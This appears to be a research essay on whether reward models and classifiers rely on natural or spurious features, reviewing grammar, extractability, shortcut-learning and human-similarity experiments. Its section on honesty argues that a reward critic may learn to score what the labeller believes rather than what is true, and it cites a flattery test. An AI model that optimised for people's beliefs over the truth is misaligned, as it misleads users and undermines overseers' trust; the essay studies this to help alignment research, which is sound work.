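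Towards_Keeperhood (2026) is more doubtful, suggesting in *What Values May an AI Learn?* that love and laughter may be hard to learn for a mind without the human brain circuits behind them. The writer also suggests that kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem to people. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argues that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice also depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history.

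The most natural nearby concept might also differ slightly from the intended one. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* defines "ideal values" as those that fully informed people would be happy for powerful systems to pursue. It tentatively suggests that the most natural concept is something simpler that underlies these values. A policy that optimised the simpler concept could then exploit the difference.

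### A model of the world and a model of the reward

Even if text models learn human concepts, a reward model might not use them to score answers. Towards_Keeperhood discusses an imagined chatbot with separate components for learning concepts and scoring answers. The "model" predicts how a user will reply to a proposed answer. The "critic" takes the model's internal activity as input and learns to predict the reward that a person will give. Towards_Keeperhood notes that current language models don't have this structure. However, the base model and the new last layer in the reward models from earlier sections have somewhat similar roles, although developers usually train the base model's weights too.

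A commenter on the post objects that natural abstraction mainly constrains the model. The hypothesis is about structure in the environment, which a system must reproduce to predict the environment. The critic only has to predict the reward. It may inherit natural concepts from the model, and it may learn some if the reward has a natural structure. But the reward is a single number, while an observation can be a whole image, so the critic has much less information from which to learn rich concepts.

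Another commenter replies that the critic still predicts the reward in terms of the model's picture of the environment, and that a single number can convey a lot over the course of training if a capable judge assigns it in varied situations. Developers increasingly have AI systems judge answers against written criteria, which can be more specific than "people prefer this response". The commenter also argues that pretraining biases these systems strongly towards human concepts, so less depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, but regards all this as progress that is not enough for optimism.

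The number of labels limits how much information the reward can convey. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the 77,000 comparisons in Skywork supply less than 10 kilobytes, less than most photographs. The real amount is even smaller, because if a network correctly gives one answer a 95% chance of being preferred, the label adds only about 0.29 bits on average.

The objection is therefore convincing as a criticism of the step from representing a feature to rewarding it. Christian and colleagues' results support the objection's claim about inheritance, since the differences between Llama and Gemma persisted in reward models trained on identical comparisons. Those reward models seem to have inherited the base models' priorities as well as their concepts, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't imply that those priorities are the intended ones.

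### When the wrong feature predicts the reward better

Towards_Keeperhood applies this reasoning to honesty. Suppose the chatbot is honest when its text matches what its model of the world represents as true. The model probably already computes mismatches between the two, because false statements affect how users reply, and the critic could learn to give these mismatches low scores. But to predict a user's reply, the model must also represent what the user believes, and it probably computes mismatches with those beliefs too. "True" and "what the human believes" are then about equally easy for the critic to use, and both are natural features in that a capable model of the world would contain them.

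The reward comes from a person who can judge only by their own beliefs, so those beliefs predict the reward better than the truth does. Suppose the person is wrong about 5% of comparisons and always prefers the answer they believe. If the score depends only on whether an answer is true, the best possible average loss is 0.20, because the network can't predict which labels will contradict the truth. The loss can fall almost to zero if the score depends on what the person believes. More comparisons of the same kind only strengthen the evidence for this unintended feature.

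This is a toy model, and Towards_Keeperhood warns that real critics may learn something much messier, such as a mix of patterns that happen to predict reward. Towards_Keeperhood also suggests that starting from human text probably helps explain why current language models mostly behave well. The training comparisons matter too, since the reward model that did well in Clymer and colleagues' flattery test was trained on visual puzzles, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

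Developers can reduce the 5% by giving people better tools for checking answers, including help from other AI systems. If they removed every error from the labels, "true" and "what the human believes" would fit the data equally well, and the choice between them would be as open as the choice between size and colour.

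## Experiments on whether meaningful features win over surface ones

To test whether learners prefer natural features, a researcher has to rank the features by naturalness before training, because a later ranking could count whatever the network learned as natural. The training data must fit a high-ranked feature and a low-ranked rival equally well, since labels that favour one would hide the network's own preference. New examples on which the two features conflict then show which one the network uses. The network must also be able to learn each feature on its own, because otherwise it may choose one only because it can't detect the other.

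The closest experiments meet these conditions to different degrees, and most use classifiers instead of reward models. A classifier scores one input at a time. Its usual loss for an example with label 1 is −log σ(score), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a single score in place of the difference between two scores. This similarity is a reason to expect reward models to rely on some of the same features. But a reward model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and people's preferences are usually noisier than the labels in these experiments.

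### Grammar against surface patterns

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, came closest to a fair test of naturalness. They tested grammatical features, which linguists use to explain how sentences work, against surface features, which a reader could check without knowing grammar. The four grammatical features were an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "ing", and a construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features were the sentence's length, a capital letter on each word, "the" as the first word, "the" anywhere in the sentence, and "the" before "a". They paired each grammatical feature with each surface feature, which gave 20 tasks.

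In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "ing" and has "the" before "a". Sentences with label 0 have neither property. In the test, the "ing" sentences have "a" before "the", and the others have "the" before "a". The test sentences also have different structures from the training sentences, so memorising the training patterns doesn't help. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the labels given by the grammatical rule (the verb form), so 1 means that the model always follows that rule and −1 that it always follows the surface rule (the word order). If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.5 means that the model follows the grammatical rule 75% of the time.

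The researchers pretrained 12 copies of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They first trained every model on each feature alone and excluded the combinations that failed this check. They then trained the models on the ambiguous sentences, in some runs replacing up to 1% of them with exceptions that fit only the grammatical rule.

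| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | The switch was already under way with no exceptions |

When the training data contained no exceptions, only RoBERTa-base showed any consistent preference for grammatical rules, and even it often followed the surface rule. Yet most models had passed most of the tests on each feature alone. The models with the least pretraining had trouble with adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction, but they could generally learn to recognise a verb form when nothing else predicted the label. Models needed over a thousand times as much pretraining text to prefer features like verb form as to represent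 them.

The evidence for this preference comes from a single large model, which was also pretrained on text from a wider range of sources. The test leaves out features that most of the models couldn't learn, such as whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings. The remaining grammatical features are much simpler than helpfulness or honesty, and Warstadt and colleagues expect higher-level features to need more pretraining.

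The models also relied on some surface features much more than others. They relied far more on capital letters than on grammatical features, but most of them relied on the grammatical feature over sentence length, even without exceptions in the training data. Length is one of the best-known spurious features in reward models, so the features a network relies on in one setting can be a poor guide to those it relies on in another. In these artificial sentences, length was unrelated to quality, unlike in much preference data.

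More pretraining does not always strengthen the preference for grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a 2023 competition that used the same test and asked entrants to build language models from at most 100 million words of text. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 0.26 on average, barely above the 0.24 of RoBERTa-base, which had far less pretraining. Two competition entries trained on 100 million words scored much higher, ELC-BERT at 0.47 and Contextualizer at 0.58. ELC-BERT has a modified network design and went through its text more than 450 times, while Contextualizer repeatedly recombined passages from different contexts. The competition wasn't designed to show which of these changes strengthened the preference.

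Most entries showed a much weaker preference. Seven of the nine leading models scored between −0.02 and 0.29, though such averages can hide strong preferences in opposite directions on different tasks. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) describe the large majority of entries as favouring surface rules, including the winner of the 10-million-word contest. That seems too strong for the winner, whose published average was 0.29.

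### How many bits it takes to extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easily a model can learn a feature, not just whether it can, and tested whether this predicts which of two features the model will use. They call a feature extractable if a classifier built on the pretrained model quickly learns to detect it accurately. They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences.

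The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it, so better predictions make the message shorter. Suppose the message covers 100 sentences, and the classifier gives the correct labels the probabilities below.

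| Block | Feature: contains "not" | Feature: verb agrees with its subject |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 sentences | 50%, costing 10 bits | 50%, costing 10 bits |
| Next 30 sentences | 95%, costing 2.2 bits | 60%, costing 22.1 bits |
| Last 60 sentences | 99%, costing 0.9 bits | 90%, costing 9.1 bits |
| Total | 13.1 bits | 41.2 bits |

If agreement is the intended feature and "not" is the spurious one, then

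relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(intended) = 13.1 / 41.2 = 0.32.

A value below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues combine this number with the evidence against the spurious feature, which they define as the share of training examples where it appears without the intended one. They expected a model to need more of these examples when the intended feature is relatively hard to extract.

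They first trained a small network from scratch on lists of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network learned to ignore the 2 when 0.1% of the training lists were exceptions. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, its description length was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network failed to learn the intended rule even when exceptions made up a large part of the training data.

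The second experiment used pretrained language models and 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the intended feature was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun before the verb. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the noun before the verb is singular, but the subject is plural. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of exceptions that gave almost perfect test performance. This share had a rank correlation with relative extractability of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models used it even if the training data contained no exceptions.

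Extractability may also explain part of the gap that Warstadt and colleagues found between representing a feature and preferring it. Two features can both pass a check on final accuracy even if one takes many more bits to describe. More pretraining could then change a model's preference by making grammatical features easier to extract, but Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths.

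Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To measure extractability, they train all the model's weights, as in the main experiment, so the result is close to a measure of how fast the model learns each feature separately. This is practical for forecasting but doesn't explain why one feature is easier to learn than the other.

Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted after training can overstate how far a model uses that feature by itself. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses spurious features that remained easy to extract from models trained on balanced data, where the feature alone no longer predicted the label. The paper explains that these features still help in combination with others. The measure is also hard to apply to a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, as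 *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes. This limits its use for AI judges that follow written instructions instead of training on comparisons.

### The same test on policies

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had the intended feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the experiment tested which prompt feature the policy used rather than what a reward model had learned from comparisons.

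When the training prompts contained no exceptions, policies earned more reward on the conflict test if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. Exceptions had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in the task with ratings and 50% in the hardest task before the policy did well on prompts with only the spurious feature. With so many exceptions in the hardest task, however, the policy seems to have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, which is right for every exception but wrong whenever the intended feature is present.

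The policies also had trouble with prompts that contained only the intended feature, which were missing from training. In most tasks, more exceptions did not reliably improve performance on these prompts. A policy can thus learn that the spurious feature alone doesn't earn a reward without learning that the intended feature alone does. The researchers excluded runs in which the policy failed to learn the simplest prompts, so the results cover only runs that at least partly succeeded.

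### Features that are easy to use but less reliable

Lovering and colleagues measured features in existing language models. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, instead built artificial data in which they could set each feature's properties. They separate how reliable a feature is from how easy it is to use:

- Predictivity is the chance that the feature on its own gives the right label.
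- Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its statistical value would justify.

A feature's availability can't explain a network's behaviour if researchers infer it from that same behaviour. Hermann and colleagues therefore manipulated two properties that they expected to make a feature more available. One is amplification, which multiplies the feature's values in the input by a constant. The other is how directly the feature appears in the input, since a network needs more computation to recover a feature that has passed through several nonlinear steps.

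Each example had an intended feature and a spurious one. Because the two were correlated, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the spurious feature. The researchers therefore calculated

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the spurious feature − the best classifier's reliance on it,

with reliance measured relative to the intended feature.

When both features gave the right label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could even prefer a less predictive feature. For example, networks were biased toward a feature that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64 times as much as one that was right 90% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

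A mathematical analysis of a very wide network with one hidden layer shows which feature the network is biased toward. With ReLU units, a common type of nonlinear unit, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A 90% predictor has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictor has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the 85% predictor once its amplification is more than about 1.28/1.04 = 1.24 times that of the 90% predictor. The analysis relies on several approximations and does not show how large the bias is.

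The same analysis finds no such bias in linear networks, where changing a feature's amplification only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant. Linear networks were also relatively unbiased in the experiments. In the earlier box example, by contrast, a linear layer relied mostly on the feature that the base model represented more strongly. One difference is that size and colour in the box example always predict the same label, whereas Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes predict different ones, which gives the network evidence about how much weight to put on each.

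The researchers found a similar pattern in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. A classifier relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. They also trained classifiers to identify types of bird in photographs where the background was correlated with the type. The classifiers used the background much more than an ideal classifier would. Removing patches or colour from the background made them more accurate on birds against misleading backgrounds.

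Availability gives a prediction in these experiments because the experimenters can change a shape's size without changing what kind of feature it is. Naturalness doesn't, because a circle is no more natural than a square, and birds and their habitats are both useful categories in biology.

### Learning human values from human-like similarities

A feature can also be "natural" in the sense that it fits how people group things. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner that judges similarity as people do is better at learning what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and judged how similar each pair of actions was. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from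 each language model in the study and measured its representational alignment as the rank correlation between its judgements and the human ones.

A simple learner then received one model's similarities, which it could not change. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's human rating. After learning from 25 actions, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback. These learners predict a numerical score, as reward models do, but they train on ratings instead of comparisons.

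The learner predicts a new action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. Suppose it knows that stealing candy has a rating of 20 and returning a wallet has a rating of 90. We measure both from a neutral 50, giving −30 and +40, and assume that the two known actions have no similarity to each other. If stealing a bicycle has a similarity of 0.9 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning a wallet, the prediction is

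50 + 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 40 = 27.

With the two similarities reversed, perhaps because the learner compares the lengths of the descriptions, the prediction would be 83.

Learners with more human-like similarities usually chose better among the new actions. The correlation between representational alignment and the average morality rating of the chosen actions was 0.63, and it was 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only on pairs of one familiar and one new action. This fits their theory that errors in those similarities do the most harm. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other ratings, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. Alignment helped with new actions in all of them except difficulty, where the correlation was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends more on the individual.

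The results were weaker for safety during learning, where the aim was for learners to avoid bad choices while they were still getting feedback. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices at this stage, although their choices were rated higher on average.

A control experiment shows that human-like similarities help with rules that follow human groupings but can hinder the learning of other rules. It compared a learner that used people's own similarity judgements with one that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions. During the feedback stage, the learner with human similarities chose actions with an average morality rating of 80.0, compared with 44.1 for the length-based learner. When the reward was the length of the description, the learner with human similarities averaged 70.2 and the length-based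 learner 80.4.

The experiment shows that a human-like sense of similarity helps a learner extend human ratings to new cases. No rival feature fitted the ratings equally well, so the experiment was not a conflict test and does not show that the learner would rely on morality rather than length if the two always matched. A conflict test could train the learner on actions whose morality ratings rise with the length of their descriptions, then test it on new actions for which that relation is reversed.

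### Where the predictors disagree

Naturalness, extractability, availability and frequency in pretraining can each be used to predict which feature a network will use. These predictions often agree, since a feature that is common in text and useful for predicting that text may also become easy to extract. They probably disagree in some cases from the grammar experiments, although Warstadt and colleagues measured neither extractability nor frequency.

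One case is the contest between irregular past-tense verbs and capital letters. Sentences in which every word starts with a capital are rare in books and encyclopedias, while verbs such as "went" are common, so naturalness and frequency both favour the verb. But the models strongly preferred capital letters, as expected if capitals are easier to extract. RoBERTa-base needed exceptions in 0.1% of the training data, or 10 sentences in 10,000, before it used the verb.

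The word "the" gives a different result. It is the most common word in English and should be very easy to detect, yet RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammatical features rather than on whether "the" was present, so a forecast based on word counts fails. Extractability can explain this result only if the long pretraining had made the grammatical features about as easy to extract as "the". Measuring description lengths could test this. Neither case refutes Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that features common in pretraining text are more salient, because that suggestion is about broad features such as a helpful tone.

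Availability and extractability can differ when a network has already learned a lot. A small bird takes up few pixels regardless of the network's training, but a network trained to recognise birds may need few bits to extract it. We would then expect the network to rely on the background if we went by availability, but might expect it to rely on the bird if we went by extractability. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background still affected networks pretrained on a large image collection. They did not compare description lengths, so the result doesn't show which measure forecasts better.

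Of these measures, extractability has the best direct evidence for predicting which features language models will rely on, and developers can measure it in a base model before they collect any preferences. But the share of exceptions needed to stop a network from relying on a surface feature varies too much between settings to apply to reward models. RoBERTa-base stopped relying on capital letters when 0.1% of its training examples were exceptions, whereas Clymer and colleagues' reward model still preferred shorter answers when 10% of its training pairs broke the pattern. The two experiments used different networks, tasks and training methods, so predictions for reward models would need separate measurements that use comparisons as training data and vary the share of conflicting pairs.

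A developer can also change the outcome by telling the model which feature to use. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, trained language models, not reward models, to follow instructions to focus on one named feature or ignore another. During training, the correct answer for the same input could change with the instruction. The trained models could also follow such instructions for features that had not appeared in training. This method, Hwang and colleagues' stated reasons, and the measurement of extractability all require someone to name a relevant feature, so none of them would reveal a spurious feature that nobody had thought to include.
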